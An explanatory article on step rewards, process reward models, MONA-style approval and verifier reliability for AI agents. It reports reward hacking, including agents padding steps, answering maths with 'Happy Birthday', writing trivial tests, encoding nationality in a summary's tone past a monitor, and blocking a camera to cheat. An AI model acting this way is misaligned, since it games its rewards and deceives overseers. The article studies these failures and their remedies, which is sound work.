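ClawGym, one of the three benchmarks behind the ProCAP figures, is the closest in the table to the heat-pump report. Its tasks include office work and data analysis. When a task has both automatic checks and a rubric, the checks count for 70% of the score and the rubric for 30%. On the analysis tasks, which are the most like a market report, adding ProCAP's step rewards to GRPO raised the 9-billion-parameter agent's score from 63.5% to 67.9% but lowered the 4-billion-parameter agent's from 60.6% to 56.9%.

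## How do agents exploit step rewards, and what prevents it?

Step rewards can also make an agent worse, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns points, whether or not it helps with the task. Suppose the heat-pump agent can take at most 60 steps, and the report needs 20 useful ones. The agent gets +1 for each step a judge considers useful, −1 for each step the judge considers wrong, and +10 for a good report. Training maximises the total.

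| What the agent does | Steps | Points for steps | Points for the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the report directly | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Adds 40 sensible but needless searches, then finishes | 60 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Keeps collecting sources and never writes the report | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Misreads a figure ten times, each time noticing, correcting and recalculating | 60 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

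The agent that does the work directly gets the lowest total. Each score is reasonable on its own, since a second source is often worth having and correcting a mistake deserves some credit. But adding the scores up rewards the agent for taking many good steps rather than for finishing. With a bonus of 50 points for the report, never finishing would no longer beat direct work, but padding would still earn 110 points, compared with 70 for direct work.

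Scores that are never positive, such as the logarithmic rewards described earlier, have the opposite effect. Extra steps can only lower the total, so an agent may do best by stopping almost immediately.

Agents found such loops long before language models. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a boat-racing agent that got points for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles through the same targets and never finished a lap. Another agent, learning to steer a bicycle, got points for moving closer to its destination. It circled the destination at varying distances, earning points each time it moved closer and evidently losing too few when it moved away to cancel the gain.

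### Bonuses that cancel out

The bicycle's designers could have charged the agent for moving away exactly what they paid it for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a general rule in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following bonus to the reward for a step from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

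Here γ is the discount on later rewards. Without discounting, the bonuses of a run with T steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀)

When the bonuses are summed over a run, every potential between the first and last states is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. All runs of a task start from s₀, so if the designer sets the potential of every finished run to zero, the bonuses total −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Adding the same amount to every run's reward cannot change which policy has the highest average reward. The discounted sum also reduces to −Φ(s₀).

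For the heat-pump agent, the potential could be the number of correct figures in its notes. The agent earns 6 points for copying six figures from the yearbook, loses 2 if it makes two of them wrong, and regains 2 when it corrects them. A needless search earns nothing. When the agent hands in the report, it loses the 6 points.

The bonuses still help, because the agent learns right away that opening the yearbook was a good move. From any point in a run, the remaining bonuses add up to −Φ of that point, so the agent's remaining reward is the final result minus a forecast of it. If the forecast is good, subtracting it removes the effect of luck and skill in the earlier steps. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, the bonuses have the same effect as adding Φ to the agent's initial value estimates. Basic GRPO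 would gain nothing from the bonuses, because it compares the total rewards of whole runs and the bonuses shift every total equally.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless one knows more about the environment. A judge that gives points for careful-sounding searches adds this unsafe kind of reward, because it adds points for each search and never subtracts them later.

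With language models, the main protection against exploitation is the deduction at the end that cancels the earlier step scores. If the state is the whole text so far, it also determines the running total of step scores, so a designer could call any running total a potential. Only the final deduction then distinguishes a harmless bonus from the sums in the table above. The progress scores of He and colleagues are also harmless, because their totals rank complete runs exactly as the outcome does.

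The guarantee covers only the designer's original goal. If the company's reviewer accepts reports with a misread column, potential-based bonuses will help the agent learn to satisfy that reviewer sooner. The guarantee also concerns the best possible policy, which training may never reach, and a badly chosen potential can slow training.

### Mistaking a means for an end

A small bonus that nobody takes back can turn the best policy into the worst one. Marklund and colleagues show this with an environment of only three states:

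- In the *common state*, the agent earns 0. When it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The next state is the *instrumental goal*, which costs 1 point per step. The agent can stay there or move on.
- Moving on leads to the *terminal goal*, which pays a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state.

With ε = 1% and M = 100, a full round lasts about 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward function wrongly gives +5 for the instrumental goal because reaching it is so useful. Under this faulty reward, staying there earns 5 points per step, while going round earns 1.03. An agent trained on it will stay at the instrumental goal forever and truly earn −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get. A bonus of just over 1 point would be enough to cause this.

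Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as a mixture of reward and value, where value means the reward a state promises for the future:

faulty reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

For any fixed amount of confusion, however slight, the optimised policy provably ends up at −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. In the numerical example, a β of about 2% is enough to cause this.

They identify two conditions that make an environment this sensitive. High-reward states must be hard to revisit, and the agent must be able to revisit some useful but unrewarding states as often as it likes. Report writing seems to fit, since the agent delivers the report once but can always collect another source. So does the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent must climb a ladder to fetch a key. A learned reward model gave high scores for climbing, and the agent stayed on the top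 rung.

This confusion can arise without carelessness, because people who compare two short stretches of behaviour naturally consider what each will lead to. An analyst prefers opening the yearbook to opening a news article because of the figures that will follow. The usual method of reward learning assumes that the choice depends only on rewards inside the stretch. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps from the same state, this method learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. Such a model can be a good guide for choosing between two candidate actions, but it becomes dangerous when training adds up its scores.

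The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, in which the agent never stops. A limit on steps and a bonus for the final report would reduce the damage in practice. A cleaner fix is to reward the advantage of an action instead of the value of the state it leads to. The best action has an advantage of zero relative to the best policy, and every other action has a negative advantage, so the agent gains nothing by lingering. This is potential-based shaping with the optimal value as the potential, so exact advantages preserve the best policy. However, Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues (2024) in which agents trained on approximate advantages did badly.

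### Scoring a run by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that summing step scores causes much of the reward hacking that led DeepSeek and others to give up on process reward models (PRMs). They trained a PRM on the human step labels released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. The PRM had given high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to faulty calculations, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem.

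Their remedy is to score a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that step's score, and later steps get zero. In the heat-pump example, the first three runs would all score +1 for their steps and the fourth would score −1. Padding and deliberate mistakes would no longer increase an agent's reward, but the bonus for the report would still be needed to distinguish an agent that finishes from one that doesn't.

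On five mathematics tests, the model averaged 39.5% before training. With summed scores, it fell to about 30% after 80 updates. With worst-step scores, it reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on verified answers alone, and it learned about three times as fast. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3%. Nearly all of this combination's advantage over verified answers alone comes from AMC23, a small set of competition questions. On the other four tests, the combination averaged 46.0% and verified answers alone 45.3%. Two other models gained about three to four points from the combination, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the five-test average suggests.

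Worst-step scoring delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. In every experiment that relied on the PRM alone, the model eventually began to exploit it, in one case after 270 updates. The model answered mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so it did not penalise a polite opening even when the response ended there. In another variant, a flaw in the way scores were compared penalised solutions with many steps, and the model learned to write one very long step.

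Models can exploit exact checks too. In one run with verified answers, the model started to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Judges can also exploit their rewards when they are the models being trained. For example, the averaged reward would have let Scout get by without ever reporting an error.

Cheng and colleagues tested worst-step scoring only on mathematics, and it suits agents less well. If the heat-pump agent misreads a column and then corrects the figure, its worst step scores as low as if it had never noticed the mistake. Training this way gives an agent little incentive to correct its mistakes unless the final result also counts toward the reward.

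### Tying the steps to the outcome and renewing the judge

Step rewards can also add up to a prediction of the outcome. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate h(t), the probability that step t is where a solution first goes irreparably wrong, given that it was fine until then. The probability that it is still fine after step t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

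With log S(t) as the potential, the reward for step t is the change in potential, log(1 − h(t)). This reward has the same form as the logarithmic rewards described earlier, and the total for a complete solution is log S(T).

Nothing cancels this sum at the end of the episode, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't guarantee that training still optimises for the true goal. The policy instead maximises the judge's prediction of success. Adding steps doesn't by itself raise that prediction, but a wrong solution that the judge predicts will succeed still earns a high reward.

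In the experiments, the conditional rewards kept training stable. Policies trained against two ordinary step judges instead wrote ever longer and more repetitive solutions, and their rewards rose while their accuracy fell. The table shows averages over six mathematics tests for the same 7-billion-parameter starting model.

| Source of the reward | Without verified answers | With verified answers |
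|---|---|---|
| Verified answers only | not applicable | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | not reported |
| Worst-step scoring | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| PRIME, which keeps updating its reward model | not applicable | 44.5% |
| Conditional rewards | 48.5% | 49.7% |

Three of the six tests are small competition sets where a few questions change the score considerably, so the differences of two or three points mean little. The gap between an ordinary PRM and the conditional rewards is harder to explain by chance.

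Another remedy, used by PRIME, is to update the judge as the policy changes. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a fixed judge gets worse because training moves the policy towards texts increasingly unlike those the judge learned from. The judge then has to extrapolate, and small changes in wording can change its scores a lot. Cheng and colleagues also call for alternating between training the judge and training the policy. In the table, PRIME does no better than worst-step scoring with a fixed judge, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

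Renewal also requires new labels. In mathematics, an answer key can provide them automatically, but for market reports, someone would have to assess new runs in every round.

### The case for supervising the process

Under all these remedies, the policy is still trained to earn a high total reward over the whole run. Stuhlmüller and Byun's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for the research organisation Ought, argues for giving up that aim where possible. People would break a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly, instead of optimising the whole system for its final result.

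One practical reason they give is that some tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy decades ahead, have no results to learn from. People already trust some work because of how it was done. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

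The other reason is safety. Any measure of results captures only what seems good, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. A system that isn't optimised for results has no such incentive. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that competition favours optimising for results, because end-to-end training can nearly always improve any single metric. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training replaced systems built from understandable parts.

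### Rewarding only the present step

Scoring each step doesn't remove the agent's incentive to make later rewards easier to earn if training still credits the step with those rewards. Suppose the heat-pump agent writes the checklist that a reviewer will later use to grade its report. A short checklist with correct items gets a good step score and makes the final grade easy to earn. Ordinary reinforcement learning will reinforce writing short checklists for both reasons.

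Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the second reason. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the work comes from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step t to maximise

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA maximises only

rₜ + approvalₜ

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight and not from finding out what eventually paid off. An easy final grade can no longer reinforce the short checklist.

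Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first two, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash with the same rewards under both methods, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

- **Writing tests, then code.** The agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and got a reward if they were correct, even if they covered very little. It then got a reward for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it wrote tests that all had the same correct answer, followed by trivial code. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
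- **Loan decisions.** The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent scored almost perfectly by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor noticed nothing. With MONA, it scored about 70%, the most it could achieve honestly.
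- **Pushing boxes.** On a small grid, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes. In neural-network versions of both agents, the ordinary one cheated in 91.5% of games and the MONA one in none, according to figures that Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took from the released data.

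The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the model finish each run and used its result as the approval. The hidden messages returned, because the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy. MONA therefore can't use most step rewards derived from outcomes, including those computed by repeatedly continuing a run, or judges that use hindsight. A judge that assesses each step from what is known at the time would be suitable.

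MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. One agent wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test. A convincing but wrong reading of the yearbook would still earn approval from a judge that missed the error. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough that the overseer can assess each one accurately and no single step can do unacceptable harm. They also stress that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behaviour, since an agent may cheat for reasons unrelated to this reward.

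### What approval costs

In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert. But real overseers don't know these values, and the agent has no incentive to take a good action that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss of performance for future systems that people can no longer evaluate, and they advise against using MONA on current ones.

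Before the MONA paper, Byrnes (2023) examined essentially the same idea in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* and thought it would make advanced AI much less capable. He agreed that it would stop training from reinforcing harmful real-world actions because they happened to succeed. But the overseer lacks the context that the agent has built up. In his example, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. The question may be excellent, but the overseer would have to learn much of what the agent knows to recognise that. The overseer must also rank the question above a thousand similar-sounding ones that lead nowhere, rather than just find it acceptable, because the agent has no other reason to prefer it. Byrnes expects the method to work worst for steps that gather information, which would matter for research tasks.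 He also doubts that it makes an agent safe, since the agent could still develop goals of its own during training.

Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, which helps an overseer catch bad steps. The overseer can also ask the agent for its reasons, use other models, or commission research before approving a step. In the discussion of a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, a reader worried that a computer-using agent would learn to impress its judge without getting anything done. One reply gave the example of an agent that is booking a restaurant and wins approval for clicking on the menu by mistake. The overseer sees the history, so it should then approve going back and clicking on the booking link. The agent would be slower but still useful. This is plausible for errors that are easy to see and undo, but less so for a misread column, which is hard to notice and hard to reverse.

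It is still unclear how well a learned judge could supply the approval. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the box-pushing task with two learned models, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Heath attributes the poor result to too little training, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from the learned judge.

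## How much reliability can an imperfect judge add?

A judge that an agent would learn to exploit in training can still be useful as a check during a run. The judge examines each step after the agent takes it, and if it finds a mistake, the agent tries to correct it. This doesn't change the agent's policy, so the agent doesn't learn to exploit the judge. But the judge sometimes flags a correct step as a mistake, and the agent may then replace that step with a wrong one.

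### When a check helps and when it hurts

Four rates determine the result. In the heat-pump task, the *catch rate* c is the chance that the judge flags a misread figure, and the *repair rate* r is the chance that the agent then corrects it. The *false-alarm rate* f is the chance that the judge flags a figure that was right, and the *breakage rate* b is the chance that the agent responds by changing it to a wrong one. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, combines them into a formula for per-step reliability after checking:

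p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The first term covers correct steps, which stay correct unless a false alarm leads the agent to break them. The second covers wrong steps that the judge catches and the agent repairs. The table applies the formula to an agent that gets 99% of its steps right without help.

| Judge | Mistakes caught and repaired (cr) | Correct steps broken (fb) | Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps |
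|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 37% |
| c = r = 0.5, f = 0.05, b = 0.2 | 25% | 1% | 98.3% | 17% |
| c = r = 0.5, f = 0.01, b = 0.05 | 25% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 45% |
| Nearly perfect | 99.95% | 0.0005% | 99.999% | 99.9% |

Checking each step with a judge that finds half of all mistakes but has a 5% false-alarm rate makes this agent worse. Out of 10,000 steps, the agent gets 100 wrong. The check repairs 25 of those but breaks 99 of the 9,900 correct steps. When false alarms are rarer and less destructive, the check still repairs 25 mistakes but breaks only five correct steps.

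Checking helps as long as (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb, which is the same as saying that p is below

cr / (cr + fb)

This limit is 96.2% for the judge with more false alarms and 99.8% for the one with fewer. The same judge can therefore help a weak agent and harm a strong one. Repeating the check doesn't get past the limit, because even if the repetitions were independent, the agent's reliability would converge to cr/(cr + fb).

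A 1,000-step task with a 99% target allows one fatal error in 100,000 steps. The errors that remain after checking are

1 − p′ = pfb + (1 − p)(1 − cr)

and either part can use up the whole allowance. If the check never breaks anything, an agent that starts at 99% must have at least 99.9% of its mistakes caught and repaired. If the check repairs everything, it can break no more than about one correct step in 100,000. The last row of the table divides the allowance evenly between the two.

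Published measurements of these rates are rare. Dastidar's come from Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst and was testing its own product. In the test, Claude Opus 4.6 edited spreadsheets, a separate program recalculated every formula, and a small trained model, the judge, compared the new values with what the task had asked for. Across the 397 tasks checked, the judge flagged eight spreadsheets, all of them wrong, and Opus repaired six. The judge approved another 32 wrong spreadsheets.

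That gives a catch rate of 20%, a repair rate of 75%, and no false alarms on 357 correct spreadsheets. The check raised the share of tasks solved from 89.75% to 91.25%. With only eight flagged cases, the repair rate could be from about 40% to 90%, and with no false alarms, there was no way to measure breakage. These are also rates for whole spreadsheets, not single steps. About 85% of the mistakes remained, even though the check could recalculate every cell.

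### Agents that check their own work

In Leni's test, six spreadsheets were repaired when a smaller, specially trained model was the judge, but only two when the model that had edited them also judged them. This was a single run, and Leni didn't try a large model from another developer as the judge, so the smaller model may have done better because of its special training rather than its independence.

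Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a much larger study of self-checking in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They ran ten agents three times each on 89 terminal tasks and used language models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. They then repeated the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests, which showed whether the solution was right when the agent began to check it.

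The agents checked 99.5% of their first solutions without being told to. When a check reported an error, it was correct 92.7% of the time. But the checks detected only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they detected. Solutions that passed the agent's own check were right 51.5% of the time.

| Agent | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Detected and repaired |
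|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 68% | 33% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 37% |

The stronger agents were much better at repairing errors but detected a smaller share of them. Perhaps they had dealt with the obvious mistakes before completing a solution, which left the ones they were less likely to notice.

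The last column is the product of the two before it. It corresponds to cr and is far below 99.9%. It understates how much the agents eventually corrected, because it covers only the first round of checking. GPT-5.5's success rate rose by 29 percentage points from its first solutions to its final ones, and the errors it detected in the first round account for about 19 of those points. The figures also depend on how accurately language models labelled the runs. On 20 runs that people reviewed, each model's labels matched theirs between 77% and 87% of the time.

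The agents' error reports were usually right, largely because two-thirds of the first solutions were wrong. The agents also flagged more than 9% of the correct solutions as wrong. If an agent got 99% of its solutions right but caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates, only about 6% of its error reports would be right. Checking would then help only if fewer than about 3% of the false alarms led the agent to break a correct solution.

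### Wrong runs that pass the judge

In best-of-N selection, for which Rahman and colleagues used Scout, the judge only picks among complete runs, so the agent makes no repairs and cannot break a correct run in response to a false alarm. If the judge rejects a good run, another good one may follow, but accepting a wrong run is a more lasting error.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this with programming tasks. They had models write programs until one passed a small set of tests, then checked that program with a more thorough set. More attempts made it more likely that some program would pass, but did not make a passing program more likely to be correct. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

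Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Suppose a run is good with probability g, and the judge accepts good runs with probability t and bad ones with probability w. One run is then both good and accepted with probability a = tg, and accepted at all with probability s = tg + w(1 − g). If the system picks at random among the accepted runs, and fails when there are none, its chance of ending with a good run after N attempts is

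(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of accepted runs that are good. The second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one run, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor doesn't depend on N, so it is the ceiling on reliability.

Suppose 75% of the agent's heat-pump reports are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the accepted reports are good, which is the ceiling on reliability with this judge.

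| Number of reports | Chance of ending with a good one |
|---|---|
| 1, without a judge | 75% |
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 84.4% |
| 3 | 88.6% |
| 5 | 89.9% |
| 100 | 90% |

With a single attempt, the judge can only lower the success rate, because a good report that it rejects can't be replaced. Iyengar found the same with real software agents. When an agent had one attempt per problem, discarding work that a language model rated doubtful lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

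Good reports outnumber bad ones by three to one, and the judge accepts good reports three times as readily as bad ones. The odds that an accepted report is good are therefore nine to one, which puts the ceiling at 90%. To reach 99%, the odds must be 99 to one, so the judge would have to accept good reports 33 times as readily as bad ones. For 99.9%, it would have to accept them 333 times as readily.

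Many systems take the run with the highest score instead of picking among the acceptable ones. The highest reliability they can reach is then the share of good runs among those with the top scores, which can be higher or lower than the share among all acceptable runs. In Iyengar's data, choosing the answer that a combination of judges scored highest solved 86% to 93% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting each answer. On difficult science questions, this method solved only 43%, less than one call to a single judge.

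A solution that passes a check only after many attempts is more likely to be a false pass, because good runs are scarce on tasks that need many attempts. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experts re-examined mathematical solutions that had passed an automatic check. They rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that needed two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models that examined the solutions found only a quarter to a half as many false passes as the experts did.

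If accepting a bad report is worse than having none, extra attempts can make the overall result worse. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the tests and a reward to each correct one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing time was free, and it was zero for weak models with heavy penalties.

### Asking more judges

One way to improve an unreliable judge is to ask it several times, or to ask several judges, and take the majority verdict. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, uses a standard result that if N independent checks each err at most a third of the time, their majority errs with probability at most e^(−N/18). By this bound, 83 checks would be enough for an error rate of 1% and 209 for one in 100,000. Lu points out that the bound does not apply to calls to a language model, because their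 errors are correlated.

Suppose a judge misses 40% of misread columns. The effect of a majority vote depends on how those misses are distributed, which the average error rate doesn't show.

| How often the judge misses each misreading | One call | Majority of 9 | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time for every misreading | 40% | 27% | 0% |
| Always for 40% of them, never for the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% |
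| 60% of the time for half, 20% for the other half | 40% | 38% | 50% |

A majority vote settles each case the way most calls to the judge would. If the judge misses a particular misreading more often than not, perhaps because the column heading is an abbreviation that the judge also misunderstands, adding votes makes the wrong verdict more likely.

Iyengar worked out that more calls to the judge lower the ceiling on best-of-N selection if they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. A third of the wrong answers to the mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of the eight language models used as judges. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and made practically no difference to the final results. On the science questions, the judges' errors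 were more scattered, and nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the final results by up to 4.8 percentage points.

Judges from different companies are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, using 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula used for correlated runs, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independent judges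 would have achieved.

Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the nine judges were also worth only two independent ones when they picked the better of two chatbot answers. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same kind of sentence pairs and found that even 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent ones. They raised the accuracy of small panels by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different mistakes.

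A stricter rule is to accept a step only if every check approves it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses such chains of checks. If each misreading had a 50% chance of passing each check, about one in 1,000 would pass ten checks. If that chance instead varied evenly from 0% to 100% across misreadings, one in 11 would pass all ten. If 5% of misreadings always fool the judge, at least 5% will pass however long the chain is. False alarms also accumulate, so ten independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of correct steps would together flag almost 10% of them.

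### A guaranteed limit on false alarms

False alarms also accumulate over the steps of a run. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of the steps in good runs and each flag stops the run, 63% of good 100-step runs will never finish. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits false alarms over the whole run, however long it turns out to be. The method works with the scores of any step judge, without retraining the judge.

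The method treats the question as a statistical test that continues throughout the run. After step t, it calculates

Mₜ = P(scores so far | the run will fail) / P(scores so far | the run will succeed)

If M is 20, the scores up to that point are 20 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. One mediocre score barely changes M, but a series of them can push it up quickly. If the two probabilities were known exactly, then by Ville's inequality at most 5% of successful runs would ever reach an M of 20, and at most 1% would ever reach 100.

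In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, so E-valuator estimates M with simple classifiers trained on past runs. It then takes a separate set of successful runs, notes the highest M that each one reached, and places the alarm threshold high enough that only a chosen share α of successful runs should ever cross it. Because the past runs are only a sample, the guarantee itself holds with probability 1 − δ. It requires at least

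n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

successful runs. For a false-alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, that is 299 runs, which matches the rule of three.

In a test on questions that require information from several articles, Sadhuka and colleagues set the limit on false alarms at 40%. E-valuator stopped 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Stopping runs whenever the judge's own score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of the failures but also stopped 60% of the successful runs. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the usual tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because some of the runs it stopped would have succeeded.

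The guarantee does not cover missed failures. A judge whose scores are unrelated to the outcome could satisfy it by almost never raising an alarm. The guarantee also assumes that somebody judged the past results correctly and that new runs resemble past ones. The second assumption fails when the agent gets further training or a different kind of task. An alarm means that the run as a whole will probably fail, but it does not identify or repair the step that went wrong.

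Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses limits missed failures instead. Calibration then requires failed runs, at least 299 of them to guarantee with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of failures go undetected. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time takes about 30,000 runs to produce that many. This version no longer limits false alarms, so with a weak judge it might stop nearly every run.

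### The rarest errors matter most

The same shortage of failures affects any judge meant to make a good agent very reliable. Showing that at most one step in 100,000 is still wrong after checking takes about 300,000 steps with no remaining errors. The table shows how many mistakes an agent makes in that many steps and what share of them the check would have to catch and repair, assuming it never breaks a correct step.

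| Agent's reliability before checking | Mistakes in 300,000 steps | Share to catch and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3,000 | 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 300 | 99% |
| 99.99% | 30 | 90% |

With a better agent, the judge needs to catch a smaller share of the mistakes. But there are also far fewer mistakes to learn from, and someone has to find them among hundreds of thousands of correct steps. The judge must still break no more than about one in 100,000 correct steps, however good the agent is.

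The remaining mistakes are also likely to be harder to recognise. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that judges detected a smaller share of wrong solutions when stronger models had written them. Strong models carried an early mistake through consistently, so their solutions lacked the contradictions that exposed weak models' errors. A misread column in a heat-pump report is hard to spot for the same reason, because every later figure agrees with the wrong one.

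Fixed tests show a similar pattern. In Iyengar's comparison of 17 models, a standard set of programming tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Still, as Stroebl and colleagues found, a weak model's passing programs are more often wrong, because it writes many more wrong programs. For judges that give scores, adjusting the passing threshold removes part of the effect. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed a larger Llama model's wrong answers more often than a smaller one's, but only nine did after Iyengar set a separate threshold for each model.

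A judge's accuracy on one agent's mistakes is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* recommends measuring a judge only on errors made by the agent it will check, since artificial errors or those of other models may not reveal the blind spots that judge and agent share. The same seems to apply to training. Luo and colleagues taught a small agent to check and repair solutions by showing it how a stronger model did so. The agent solved 33.3% of the terminal tasks when the examples started from its own attempts and 29.2% when they started from the stronger model's. Each time an agent improves, its developers would thus have to collect its remaining mistakes again, and those mistakes become harder to find.

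## Can an agent become highly reliable without learned step rewards?

An agent's last remaining mistakes are the hardest to train a judge to recognise, so developers have good reason to look for alternatives to learned judges. Some systems already complete long tasks by voting, using exact checks, training on final results, or undoing mistakes. These systems are the best evidence against the claim that agents need learned step rewards, but the strength of that evidence depends on what each system needs to work.

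### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Language models that write out a whole solution in one go rarely succeed with more than six disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, to solve the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move.

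The MAKER system makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call gives the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then accepts that answer and goes on to the next move.

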